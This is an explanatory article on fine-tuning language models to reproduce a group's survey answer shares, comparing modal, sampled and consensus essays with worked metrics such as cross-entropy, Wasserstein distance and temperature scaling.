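# What a language model should write when asked for one opinion after training on a group's survey answers

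## Training a model on a group's survey answers

A language model is a program that continues text. Given some words, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats the process. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing to produce a base model, which can continue a document in many different voices. Most developers then train it further to follow instructions and act as an assistant, which produces a post-trained model. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on a narrower set of examples, and it can start from either a base model or a post-trained model.

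In the past few years, researchers have begun to fine-tune models on opinion polls. They want a model that answers a survey question in the same proportions as a group of people. The shares of the group that choose each option are the group's answer distribution. A pollster could use such a model to test a questionnaire before paying for interviews, and a market researcher could use it to question simulated customers. Related work retrains a model's preferences to follow a group's votes.

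Suppose a city asks its residents, "Should the city close its centre to cars?", and 60% answer "always", 30% "at weekends only" and 10% "never". A researcher fine-tunes a model until it gives those answers in the same proportions. A user then asks the model for a short essay giving one opinion on the question. The essay could defend permanent closure, which is the modal view, the one held by more residents than any other. It could defend a sampled view, drawn at random with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Or it could be a survey of positions, setting out several of the residents' opinions. Which of these the model *ought* to write is partly a question of values, and experiments can't settle that part. Which of them the training pushes it to write is a separate question, and most of it can be answered with arithmetic.

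### How a model comes to match the shares

To ask a model the car question, a researcher types it out, lists the options as A, B and C, and ends the prompt with "Answer:" so that the most likely next token is a letter. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) converted 1,498 questions from the American Trends Panel, a long-running Pew Research Center survey, into prompts of this form and named the collection OpinionQA. They recorded the probability of each letter, ignored all other tokens, and rescaled the letters' probabilities to add up to one.

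The model gives each letter a score. To turn the scores into probabilities, it raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. For example, scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 for A, B and C become about 6, 3 and 1, which give probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. One run therefore gives the full distribution of answers, so there is no need to draw a thousand answers and count them.

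Without special training the shares often come out badly wrong. Santurkar and colleagues found that one of OpenAI's post-trained models of the time put more than 99% on approval of Joe Biden. Fine-tuning corrects the scores, and for that it needs a loss, a number that is high when the model's shares are off and low when they are right. The usual choice is cross-entropy:

L = −[p(A) ln q(A) + p(B) ln q(B) + p(C) ln q(C)]

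Here p is the group's share for each letter and q is the model's probability. If the model matches the residents at 60/30/10, the loss is 0.898. At 80/15/5 it is about 1.003. At 98/1/1 it rises to 1.854, because the logarithm makes the loss large when the model gives a very low probability to an answer that 30% of residents gave. If the loss merely counted correct guesses, the model would do best to put nearly all its probability on the most popular letter.

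A model whose shares match the residents' has the lowest possible loss, because the loss is the sum of two parts. One is the entropy of the residents' own answers, 0.898, which no change to the model can reduce. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the residents' shares to the model's, which is zero when the two sets of shares are identical and positive otherwise. For the model at 80/15/5 it is 0.105. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) uses cross-entropy because matching the shares minimises it. Other researchers minimise the KL divergence directly, which has the same minimum because the two losses differ only by a constant.

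The slope of the loss with respect to a letter's score equals the model's share for that letter minus the group's. If the model's shares for A, B and C are 80/15/5 and the group's are 60/30/10, the slopes are +0.20, −0.15 and −0.05, so a training step lowers A's score and raises the other two. The slopes shrink toward zero as the model's shares approach the group's.

In practice, training stops near the lowest point, and how near depends on the data. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how often two independent answers to the same prompt match. For the residents, this match rate is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. For a model at 80/15/5 it is 0.665, so the model repeats answers too often. Three of the four models they tested began with a median match rate 1.6 to 2.9 times the human level, and all four came close to the human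 level after enough training on answers from three large surveys. They also prove that the gap between the model's match rate and the human one cannot exceed the square root of the KL divergence. In this example, the gap is 0.205 and the limit is 0.32.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a less reassuring result. They trained base models on answers from two opposed groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mixed in fixed proportions. On questions covered by the training, the models sided with the better-represented group more often than its share of the data warranted, though letting them reason before answering mostly removed the excess. Each example gave one group's majority answer rather than the full shares, so the result suggests a risk in survey training but doesn't test it directly. Still, a training recipe may not reach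 the minimum of its loss, even when that minimum is in the right place.

### Measuring the mismatch

To measure how close a model's shares of answers are to the group's, researchers can use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. Between 60/30/10 and 80/15/5, the differences are 20, 15 and 5 points, so the distance is 0.20, meaning that one answer in five would have to move to another option for the two sets to match. The distance ranges from 0 for identical shares to 1 for shares with no overlap.

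Total variation doesn't account for the distance between answers. "Always", "at weekends only" and "never" lie on a scale, so a model that counts supporters of permanent closure as opponents of any closure is off by two steps. That is a worse mistake than counting them as supporters of weekend closure, which is off by one.

Wasserstein distance accounts for how far apart the options are. With the options numbered 1, 2 and 3, it is the sum of the gaps between the residents' and the model's running totals, which add up the shares from the first option onwards. The residents' totals after "always" and "at weekends only" are 0.60 and 0.90, and those of the 80/15/5 model are 0.80 and 0.95, so the distance is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. Santurkar and colleagues divide the distance by its maximum, the number of options minus one, which gives 0.125 here.

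| Model's shares (always / weekends / never) | Cross-entropy | Total variation | Wasserstein, divided by 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 0.898 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 / 50 / 10 | 0.988 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 80 / 15 / 5 | 1.003 | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| 40 / 30 / 30 | 1.031 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 98 / 1 / 1 | 1.854 | 0.38 | 0.235 |

The three middle rows have the same total variation. But the model at 40/30/30 moves a fifth of the residents from one end of the scale to the other, so its Wasserstein distance is twice that of the model at 40/50/10.

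### SubPOP

Among the studies discussed here, *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest openly described test of the method on American opinion surveys. Its dataset, SubPOP, has 3,362 questions and about 70,000 pairs, each made up of a group and the distribution of its answers to one question. Suh and colleagues used 3,229 questions from the American Trends Panel for training and kept the other 133, from the General Social Survey run by NORC at the University of Chicago, for evaluation. The training covers 22 groups, including Southerners, Democrats, college graduates, Muslims and people with incomes under $30,000.

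To specify the group, the prompt starts with a question about the respondent and its answer, such as "South" for where in the United States they live. It then includes an instruction to keep that answer in mind for the survey question. The loss is the KL divergence between the shares of the group that chose each option and the model's probabilities for the options' letters.

Training lowered the base model Llama-2-7B's average Wasserstein distance on OpinionQA from 0.173 with prompting alone to 0.106. The training data included none of the OpinionQA questions. Giving every option the same probability scores 0.178, so the model was hardly better than that before training. Redrawing a sample from the same human respondents scores 0.031, which is about the best score any prediction could get. Across four models, Suh and colleagues report reductions against the best alternative of 32 to 46% on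 OpinionQA (the averages in their main table give 32 to 40%) and 39 to 42% on the General Social Survey questions.

Training on the whole distribution of each group's answers matters. The same model trained only on each group's most common answer had a distance of 0.163 on OpinionQA, little better than with no training.

The gains also carried over to groups absent from the training data. SubPOP contains no age groups, yet fine-tuning closed an average of 44.7% of the gap between prompting and the human floor for the four age groups, compared with 46.7% for the groups it did contain. The weakest results were for small or mixed categories, such as Orthodox Christians (about 30%). The model's predictions also varied with the group's name. After training on only two levels of education, its predictions for six levels differed in roughly the same way as real respondents' answers.

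*Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to be careful about that last finding. The researchers trained models on the World Values Survey with prompts like "How would someone from Andorra answer the following question", then tested them with the wrong country in the prompt. The post-trained version of Llama3-8B kept about four fifths of its improvement, and the base version kept about half. Much of what the models learned was therefore how people in general distribute their answers across survey options. The models also did clearly worse on new questions than on new countries.

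Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, later applied the method on a larger scale, training a model on more than 12 million published group distributions from about 40 European countries. The model starts from the national result and predicts how a group's answers differ from it. On 278 held-out questions, the average total variation distance between its predictions and the groups' actual answers was 0.045. Imam founded the company that sells the system and has not released the model. On a separate set of new questions, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 were more accurate than the specialised model, even though they had no such training and saw only a few examples in the prompt.

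### What the loss leaves open

All of these losses apply only to the token after "Answer:". An essay has several hundred tokens and follows a different prompt, and none of the losses apply to those tokens. A model could therefore reach the perfect 0.898 on the car question and still defend cars in every essay it wrote.

Fine-tuning a model on answer letters changes weights that it also uses for prose, so the training may affect its essays too, but this is not guaranteed. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites evidence that, in instruction-tuned models, the probabilities of the answer letters often disagree with the answer the same model gives in text. Jo saw no discernible change in free-form answers after survey training.

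Even if transfer were perfect, it would be unclear what should transfer, because very different writers fit the same 60/30/10.

Three different descriptions of the model give the same loss of 0.898. In the first, the model is a crowd of a hundred residents with firm views, and each run picks one of them at random. Sixty favour permanent closure, thirty favour closure at weekends and ten are against it. In the second, the model is one undecided person who, on any given day, has a 60% chance of saying "always", a 30% chance of saying "at weekends only" and a 10% chance of saying "never". In the third, the model is a reporter who has read the poll and picks letters at the published odds without holding any of the views.

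The crowd, the undecided person and the reporter would write different essays. One member of the crowd would argue firmly for one policy, and next time a different member may argue for another. The undecided person might write hesitantly, leaning towards closure but worrying about weekday deliveries. The reporter would report the poll results.

*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a model of survey answers by Zaller and Feldman (1992), in which a respondent averages over whatever considerations come to mind at the moment of answering. On that account, much of the spread in a poll may be variation within people rather than differences between them. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, also distinguish the probability of one person's unknown answer from the frequency of that answer across people. Asking every resident twice would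 help separate firm disagreement from indecision. People with firm views would repeat themselves every time, while equally undecided people answering afresh would do so only 46% of the time. Asking each person once doesn't provide this information, and neither does running the model twice, because each run starts afresh and the letters match 46% of the time whether one imagines a firm or an undecided person writing them.

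Changing the form of the training data doesn't help either. Suh and colleagues also replaced each set of percentages with about a hundred separate one-letter answers in the same proportions, which looks much more like many people answering individually. The distance on OpinionQA was 0.107, compared with 0.106 when training on percentages.

The crowd and the reporter correspond to abilities that researchers can measure separately. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes emulation, in which a model produces many individual answers whose shares add up to the group's distribution, from estimation, in which it states the percentages directly. The study compared three base models with their post-trained counterparts on 59 economic questions, without any survey fine-tuning. For emulation, the models answered in free text, as if in an interview, and another model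 sorted the answers into the survey's options. The base version of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo came closer to the group's distribution when emulating, with an average total variation distance of 0.274, compared with 0.427 for the post-trained version. The post-trained version came closer when estimating, at 0.185 compared with 0.223.

The base models lead here, but the models they beat did poorly. Giving every option equal probability would have scored 0.271, although by Wasserstein distance the base models did beat that baseline almost everywhere. The comparison does show that a model can be fairly good at reporting what share of a group gives each answer and bad at writing as the group's members, so success at one is weak evidence about the other.

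The prompts used in SubPOP and by Cao and colleagues also name a group, while a user who types "Write an essay on whether the city should close its centre to cars" doesn't. The model may have learned to reproduce the residents' shares only when a prompt includes the word "residents", and without that word it might write whatever it wrote before training. The mismatch is smaller when the training prompts leave out the group too, as in Jo's example question about federal spending on education, but then the model has to treat one surveyed population's views as its default for every user.

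### Three essays and three kinds of pluralism

One candidate is an essay that argues for the group's most common view. It might open, "The city should close its centre to cars for good, and give the streets back to people on foot." The model would take that stance every time it was asked, where "stance" means the position a reader would think the essay defends.

If the model sampled a view, about six in ten of its essays would open that way. Three would say something like "Keep cars out on weekends and leave weekdays as they are", and one would argue for leaving the roads open.

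A survey of positions might begin, "Six residents in ten want the centre closed to cars at all times, three would close it only at weekends, and one would never close it", and then explain each position.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines the terms that most later writers use for these choices. A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population if it is as likely as that population to give any particular response to a prompt. Survey fine-tuning aims for this when the model picks an answer letter, and the sampled view extends it to prose. A model is Overton-pluralistic if it gives all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it. A single response can combine these answers, so the survey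 of positions meets this definition, provided that someone decides whether 10% of the population is a significant swath.

A model is steerably pluralistic if, given an attribute such as a value, a school of thought or a group, it responds in a way that faithfully reflects that attribute. A model told to write as a resident who wants weekend closures should argue for them. Writing as "the residents" is harder because, as Sorensen and colleagues note, members of a population may still disagree. The model could give the most common view, but their definition does not require it to.

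Wu and Bodhwani (2026) add in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that none of these goals can be tested until someone states whose opinions count. In their example, two groups are the same size, and 80% of one and 20% of the other favour an option. A model that swaps the two figures gets both groups wrong but still matches the overall 50%.

There is also little data on essays for a model to match. Sorensen and colleagues list this problem among the limits of distributional pluralism, noting that for many open-ended requests it is unclear whether data exist on how often people give each response. The city's poll recorded which of three options each resident chose, but no one collected essays from them.

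## The view that the essay should state the group's most common opinion

A user who asks for one opinion gets one essay, so the model has to choose one view to defend, even if only 60% of residents favour permanent closure. The simplest argument for choosing the most common opinion is that it is the best guess at what any given resident thinks.

### The best single guess

Suppose someone shows the finished essay to a randomly chosen resident and asks, "Is this what you think?" If the essay argues for permanent closure, the resident says yes 60% of the time. If the model instead picks the essay's view at random, in proportion to how many residents hold each view, the resident says yes only 46% of the time, which is how often two randomly chosen residents give the same answer.

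No other policy matches a random resident more often than stating the most common opinion. A model that writes essays for "always", "at weekends only" and "never" with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c* matches a random resident with probability 0.6*a* + 0.3*b* + 0.1*c*. This is a weighted average of the three shares, so it can't exceed the largest, 0.6. The same reasoning works for any group and any number of options. It assumes that a near miss is worth no more than a complete miss, and much of the case against stating the most common opinion depends on rejecting that assumption.

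A model with a fixed stance is also easier to check. An auditor who reads a few of its essays on the car question knows the stance of the rest. If the model samples its view, the auditor has to read 29 essays to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one in favour of leaving the roads open. Sorensen and colleagues, who make the case for matching a population's distribution, accept that randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs to be tightly controlled. A council that put such a model on its website would probably want to know in advance which view it would argue for.

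However, only the matching argument supports stating the most common opinion in particular. Predictability alone does not, because a model that always argued for weekend closure would be just as easy to audit.

### Scoring models against one answer per group

In *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*, Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023) grouped Pew respondents by political affiliation and treated the answer most members of a group chose as the correct one. They told a version of GPT-3 to think of itself as a Democrat, a Republican or an independent and to pick an answer. It picked the group's most common answer 56.6% of the time on average, compared with 54.9% when the prompt named no affiliation. The researchers took this as a sign that language models are good at modelling a representative individual of a group.

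Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sociodemographic Prompting*, call the assumption of a single majority answer a fallacy, because members of a group don't all share the same beliefs. Hwang and colleagues' own data support the objection. Agreement between pairs of people with the same demographic traits was around 0.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

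Kambhatla and colleagues direct the criticism at four earlier studies, but it fits some better than others. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) compared models with individual people's ratings. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Choi and colleagues, 2023) compared them with each group's average rating. But Sun and colleagues do start from the premise behind the modal essay, that individual judgments vary yet a model "can generate only a single prediction" unless someone tells it to output a distribution.

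The objection is right as a criticism of measurement. If residents split 60/30/10, with "always" the most common answer, a model that matches that split and a model at 98/1/1 get the same mark on a test against the majority answer, although the second gives only 2% probability to the answers that 40% of residents chose. The objection is weaker against an essay that states the most common opinion, because the user asked for one opinion and any single opinion leaves out the disagreement. It does rule out presenting that opinion as the group's, since "Residents want the centre closed for good" is false of four residents in ten.

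The best guess is more accurate when more of the group agrees, and agreement varies widely between questions. Hu and Collier measured how much of the variation in people's answers their background and, where recorded, their attitudes and behaviour could explain. These factors explained at most 10.6% of the variation in each of ten sets of subjective ratings, such as how offensive a comment is or how polite an email is, but 72% of the variation in votes in the 2012 American presidential election. An essay giving the most common Republican view of a presidential candidate will therefore give a view that most Republicans share, but knowing someone's group does little to predict whether they will find an email rude.

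### Small pluralities and near-ties

The most common opinion may have little support. If five options have shares of 24%, 19%, 19%, 19% and 19%, an essay stating the most common one contradicts the views of 76% of the group. It is also only slightly better as a guess at a random member's opinion, matching 24% of the time, compared with 20% for an opinion sampled in proportion to these shares.

Near-ties are worse, because the essay can flip when almost nothing has changed. Suppose a poll of 1,000 residents finds 410 for "always", 400 for "at weekends only" and 190 for "never". If six of the 410 had chosen weekends instead, weekends would lead by 406 to 404. The two sets of shares differ by a total variation distance of only 0.006, yet every essay would switch from one policy to the other. The leader can also change between polls without anyone changing their mind. If the whole city is split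 41/40/19, a new poll of 1,000 people will put weekend closure ahead about 36% of the time. The model adds further error, and even the average error of Imam's European system is more than seven times the change that flips the essay here.

The result also depends on how the pollster divides the options. In the original poll, 60% chose "always". If the questionnaire had split that answer into "always, from next year", "always, after a trial" and "always, once the tram line opens", each might have drawn 20%. Weekend closure, at 30%, would then be the most common answer, and the model would write in favor of it even though twice as many people want permanent closure. An essay also usually takes a position on several questions, and the most common answers to them can conflict.

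A model that always states the most common opinion never presents the minority views. Ten thousand of its essays on the car question would contain no case for weekend closure or for open roads. A minority of 49% would be left out as completely as a minority of 1%. This matters little to one user who wants one essay, but a great deal if the same model writes for the whole city.

One reply is to state the level of support along with the view, as in "The city should close its centre to cars for good, as six in ten residents say." Sorensen and colleagues suggest something similar for responses that list several answers, where stating the support for each would help to avoid false balance. Readers of a modal essay would then know that four in ten residents disagree or, in a near-tie, that the lead is tiny. This keeps the essay from misleading them, but it still wouldn't give the minority's reasons,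 and its position could still flip.

The figure also has to be right. Grief-Albert and colleagues asked a post-trained model for percentages, and its average error was large enough to put the wrong option first in a close poll. Unless a model can look up the poll, giving a precise figure could make its essay more misleading.

### Mode, median and average

The mode is only one way to reduce a group's opinions to one. When the options lie on a scale, as in the car question, the median is another. It is the view of the person in the middle when everyone is lined up in order of their answers. A third is the average, which requires a number for each option.

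With shares of 60/30/10, the mode and the median are both "always". With shares of 40/25/35, the mode is still "always", but the resident in the middle of the line favours closure at weekends only. Which of the two is the better choice depends on what counts as a mistake:

| Rule | What it keeps as low as possible | Result at 60/30/10 | Result at 40/25/35 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mode | Chance of not matching a random resident | "Always" | "Always" |
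| Median | Average number of steps from a resident's view | "Always" | "At weekends only" |
| Average | Average squared number of steps | 1.5, halfway between "always" and "at weekends only" | 1.95, close to "at weekends only" |

When 40% of residents want permanent closure, 25% want weekend closure and 35% want no closure, an essay for permanent closure matches the most residents. But it is on average 0.95 steps from a resident's view, because it is two steps from the 35% who want no closure. An essay for weekend closure is on average only 0.75 steps away. Permanent closure, though the most common opinion, would also lose a straight vote to weekend closure by 60 to 40 if the residents who want no closure prefer weekend closure to permanent closure.

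This is a serious problem for the modal view only on questions whose answers have a natural middle. If the city asks whether to build a pool, a library or a park, no option lies between the others, so there is no median to prefer.

The average has a different fault in that it can be a position nobody holds. In the original poll, it falls halfway between "always" and "at weekends only". An essay based on that average might propose closing the centre from Thursday to Sunday, which wasn't among the options, or argue vaguely that the city should "probably restrict cars to some extent". *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives a real example in which four men and four women rated how offensive an online comment was on a five-point scale. The men all chose the second or third point. Two of the women chose the lowest point, one the middle and one the highest. Both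 groups have the same average, between the second and third points, but no woman chose the second.

Sorensen and colleagues similarly object that the usual training of assistants on human preferences implicitly fits a model to an "average" preference and so treats disagreement between people as noise. An averaged essay does the same, and the reader cannot tell. Of the three rules, only the mode is sure to give a view that somebody in the poll chose. When half the group is at each end of the scale, even the median can fall in the middle, which nobody chose.

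### Statements that most members can endorse

A model could write a new opinion that most people in the group would accept, instead of choosing among the opinions they already hold. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues did this with DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022). Their 3,211 British participants, mostly in groups of four or five, wrote short opinions on questions such as "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?" The fine-tuned model read a group's opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements. A second model predicted how much each member would agree with each candidate, and the system returned the one with the highest average predicted agreement.

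In the speed-limit example, two participants thought most limits were fine and one wanted them lower, citing pollution and fuel. The resulting statement was in favor of keeping the current limits, enforcing them more strictly near schools, and educating people more about how speed affects fuel use and pollution. It combined the majority's position with some of the dissenter's reasons, which an essay giving only the most common opinion would not need to include.

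Groups preferred these statements to those of Chinchilla with prompting alone more than 70% of the time. Participants rated the model's best statement above the best opinion written by another member of their group 65% of the time. On about half of the questions, a group's members began on different sides of a simple "We should..." statement. In 40.8% of those cases, everyone in the group at least mildly agreed with a candidate statement. When the researchers secretly left some members' opinions out of the prompt, those members agreed less with the result, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, so the model was using the opinions it received and not just writing agreeable prose.

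Unanimity is easier to reach on a vague statement, so these figures don't distinguish real compromise from vagueness. Bakker and colleagues also warn that someone could misrepresent the minority by presenting a consensus statement as everybody's view.

The follow-up, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), tested a system called the Habermas Machine with 5,734 participants. The system ranks candidate statements by a simulated election, shows the group the winners, collects written criticism and revises. Participants preferred its first statements to those of human mediators by 56% to 44%. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the comparison is weak evidence about professional mediators.

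Minority opinions had more influence on these statements than they would if each statement gave only the group's most common opinion. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and in an analysis of the wording their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the criticism. Participants' own views still moved towards the majority's more often than towards the minority's. Tessler and colleagues also point out that people may endorse a statement because it records their disagreement fairly, even if they don't hold the opinion in it, and that a statement need not express a single view. Some of these statements are therefore closer to a summary of several positions than to the one opinion the user asked for.

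How the system counts the simulated votes is a choice about fairness. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, note that a designer could change the counting rule to give minorities more say. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, argue that the Habermas Machine's rule is "inherently majoritarian", since even a slight majority can override everyone else. They propose letting a set of voters veto a statement if their share of the group, plus the share of all possible statements that they all prefer to it, exceeds 100%.

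At 40/25/35, the 35% who want no closure can block "always" if they prefer weekend closure to it, because they then rank two of the three options above it, and 35% plus 67% is more than 100%. The 40% who want permanent closure can block "never" in the same way, which leaves only weekend closure. At 60/30/10, "always" survives too, unless most of the weekend group would rather have no closure than a permanent one. So the veto rules out the most common opinion only when enough people rank it last.

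Chooi and colleagues tested several voting rules on six political topics, with 100 simulated voters and 100 statements for each. They scored each winner by how far it fell short of the veto standard, where 0 is best. On abortion, a veto-based rule scored 0.0008 and the Habermas Machine's rule scored 0.011. Choosing the statement with the most first-place votes scored 0.087, worse than the 0.061 for a statement picked at random, and it also did worse than random on the other five topics. Each election used only 20 voters and 20 statements, so a statement could win with the support of only a few voters. The result is therefore evidence against choosing the most common opinion when opinion is fragmented, but much weaker evidence against it when a group is split 60/30/10.

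Asking a language model to write the common ground directly worked fairly well for mixed groups but not for conservative ones. On abortion, a model given 20 of the conservative voters' statements scored 0.231, while a random pick scored 0.175. When a model is asked to write a consensus for a group unlike its usual users, it may attribute its own default opinion to the group.

Some critics doubt that one agreed text is the right goal. Volpe (2025), cited in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never said discussion should aim at consensus. Fish and colleagues, whose work *Habermolt* (2026) lists among the field's theoretical foundations, instead select several statements that represent a group proportionally.

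A consensus statement also needs information that an ordinary poll doesn't collect. Bakker and colleagues had each person's written opinion and ratings of several drafts. The city's poll recorded one choice per resident, so it doesn't show whether the 60% who want permanent closure would accept closing the centre at weekends first and reviewing the rest after a year, or would regard that as a defeat.

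## The view that the essay should speak for one member drawn at random

To write an essay that speaks for one resident drawn at random, the model needs only the poll's shares, which it learned in training, whereas a compromise statement would require more. If the training transfers to essays in the most literal way, the model's essays will split 60/30/10, as its survey answers do.

The people who argue for this view mostly have a simulated population in mind, not a user who wants advice. Sorensen and colleagues call distributional pluralism crucial when a model stands in for a population, for example to test a survey before real people see it. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, want repeated outputs from one model to be as varied as the group it represents. Jo's example is book reviews. Models write overwhelmingly positive ones, and a developer might want them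 as mixed as the reviews people post on Goodreads.

For these purposes, the whole collection of essays matters more than any one of them. A modal essay agrees with a random resident more often than a sampled one does (60% against 46%). But a thousand modal essays would all defend permanent closure, at a total variation distance of 0.40 from the residents' answers, while a thousand sampled essays would be at a distance of about zero.

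Sampling also handles near-ties and split options better than the modal view does. When six people in a poll of 1,000 switch from "always" to "at weekends only", the share of essays for permanent closure drops only from 41% to 40.4%. If the pollster splits "always" into three versions that get 20% each, six in ten essays still argue for permanent closure. And each essay defends a position that some resident chose, while an essay based on the average may defend one that nobody chose.

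### Drawing a stance, then writing

A model can produce a sampled essay in two steps. It draws a stance from the group's shares and then writes an essay in defence of that stance. Yao and colleagues express this as a formula, which in the terms used here is:

P(essay | question, group) = Σ P(stance | question, group) × P(essay | question, stance)

The sum runs over the possible stances. The first factor is the poll result for that stance, which is 0.6, 0.3 or 0.1. The second covers everything else about the essay, such as its arguments and tone. An essay for open roads should be rare, but it can be just as good as the others.

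Language models don't normally work in these two steps. They pick one token at a time, and no token is reserved for choosing a side. This is harmless if the probabilities are right throughout, because the first sentence that takes a side then acts as the draw and the rest of the essay follows from it. The danger is that later paragraphs may switch sides. If a model chose a side afresh for each of five paragraphs, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, only 8% of its essays would hold one position throughout. Yet 60% of its paragraphs would favour permanent closure, so anyone who counted paragraphs would find that they matched the poll.

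Even if each essay argues consistently for one position, the positions may not appear as often in the essays as they do in the survey answers. An essay might open with "Few questions divide this city so sharply", which suits all three positions, and take a side only in its third sentence, at a word that the survey training never targeted. Sampling the model's answer to the survey question first, in the trained format, and then having it write an essay for that answer avoids this problem.

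A short program could make the draw instead of the model. It could pick a random number from 1 to 10 and prompt the model to defend permanent closure for 1 to 6, weekend closure for 7 to 9 and open roads for 10. For a poll with three options, this is easier than training the model to make the draw itself. But an outside random number generator doesn't help when nobody can list the valid outputs in advance, as Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*. They trained 12 models to draw numbers from stated mathematical distributions. The error typically fell by a factor of two to four on kinds of distribution left out of the training. The models also gave more varied answers to requests such as naming a random city, though some got worse at arithmetic.

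Yao and colleagues trained both steps together. They used survey questions with answer shares for the United States, Pakistan and South Africa, and had GPT-3.5 write a reply supporting each answer. The model learns to write a stance token before its reply. One part of the loss moves the token's probabilities towards the country's shares, and the other teaches the model to prefer replies that fit the stance it has drawn. Ordinary preference training has no stance token, so replies for and against the same policy give the model conflicting training signals, and it tends to favour the majority's replies.

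The first step worked well. For American answers and the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia, the average Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's stances and the real shares was 0.068 (0 means identical), compared with 0.122 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.352 after ordinary preference training. The second step is more doubtful, and correct shares of stances are not much use if the essay doesn't follow the stance. GPT-4o judged that only 58% of the replies contained the opinion the model had just drawn. The judge may have been strict, because GPT-4o's own replies passed only 55% of the time. Pythia is also a small, old model.

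In another of the paper's examples, the trained model was asked about the European Union's response to climate change. It drew "very bad job", an answer with 8% support, and called the policies "a complete failure". Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that the method represents minorities fairly. A single reply can't show that, because fair representation would require about 8% of replies to take this view.

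### What temperature does

Raising the temperature is an obvious way to get more varied essays. This setting flattens or sharpens the model's probabilities before it picks each token. Each probability is raised to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. The table shows how other temperatures change three models' shares for "always", "at weekends only" and "never", in rounded percentages.

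| Model | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 | *T* = 4.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct shares | 78 / 20 / 2 | 60 / 30 / 10 | 47 / 33 / 19 | 40 / 34 / 26 |
| Nearly always the same answer | 100 / 0 / 0 | 98 / 1 / 1 | 83 / 8 / 8 | 60 / 20 / 20 |
| Wrong order | 20 / 78 / 2 | 30 / 60 / 10 | 33 / 47 / 19 | 34 / 40 / 26 |

If the model already gives the answers in the right shares, any temperature other than 1 makes them wrong. A model that nearly always gives the same answer can reach 60% for "always" at a temperature of 4.2, but it still gives the other two answers equal shares. A model that gives weekend closure the largest share does so at every temperature.

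Jo measured how closely a small Llama model's answers to the OpinionQA questions matched human answers. The average Wasserstein distance between the two was 0.22 without any adjustment and 0.17 with the best single temperature. Choosing the best temperature for each question lowered it to 0.11, but that requires already knowing the human answers. Fine-tuning reached 0.13 on questions the model had not seen.

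*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) notes that a higher temperature also tends to pull the average opinion towards the centre of an ordered scale. Starting from the correct shares, with the options numbered 1 to 3, raising the temperature to 2 moves the average from 1.5 to 1.72, so the simulated city favours closure less than the real one does.

Raising the temperature causes a further problem in an essay, because it affects every token, not just those that decide the stance. Suppose the right next word has a probability of 90%, and 10,000 wrong ones share the other 10% equally. At a temperature of 4.2, the right word's chance falls below 0.2%, and the essay becomes gibberish. Smaller increases mostly change the phrasing. *Intent Factored Generation* (Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) therefore has the model write a few keywords or a summary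 at a high temperature, then the full text at a lower one. This makes the ideas more varied while keeping the text coherent, but a high temperature in the first step is no more likely than before to produce the right shares.

Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, compared five post-trained models with human writers. They measured the share of human texts that had at least one model text close to them in meaning. For Harry Potter fan fiction, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 increased this share from 40% to 53%, while a second sample of human texts reached nearly 90%. At the higher temperature, the models also strayed outside the human range slightly more often, but human writers did so even more often, so that alone isn't a fault. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports that at a temperature of about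 1.9, a model's text was as varied as its training data, as measured by entropy, but still didn't match the data.

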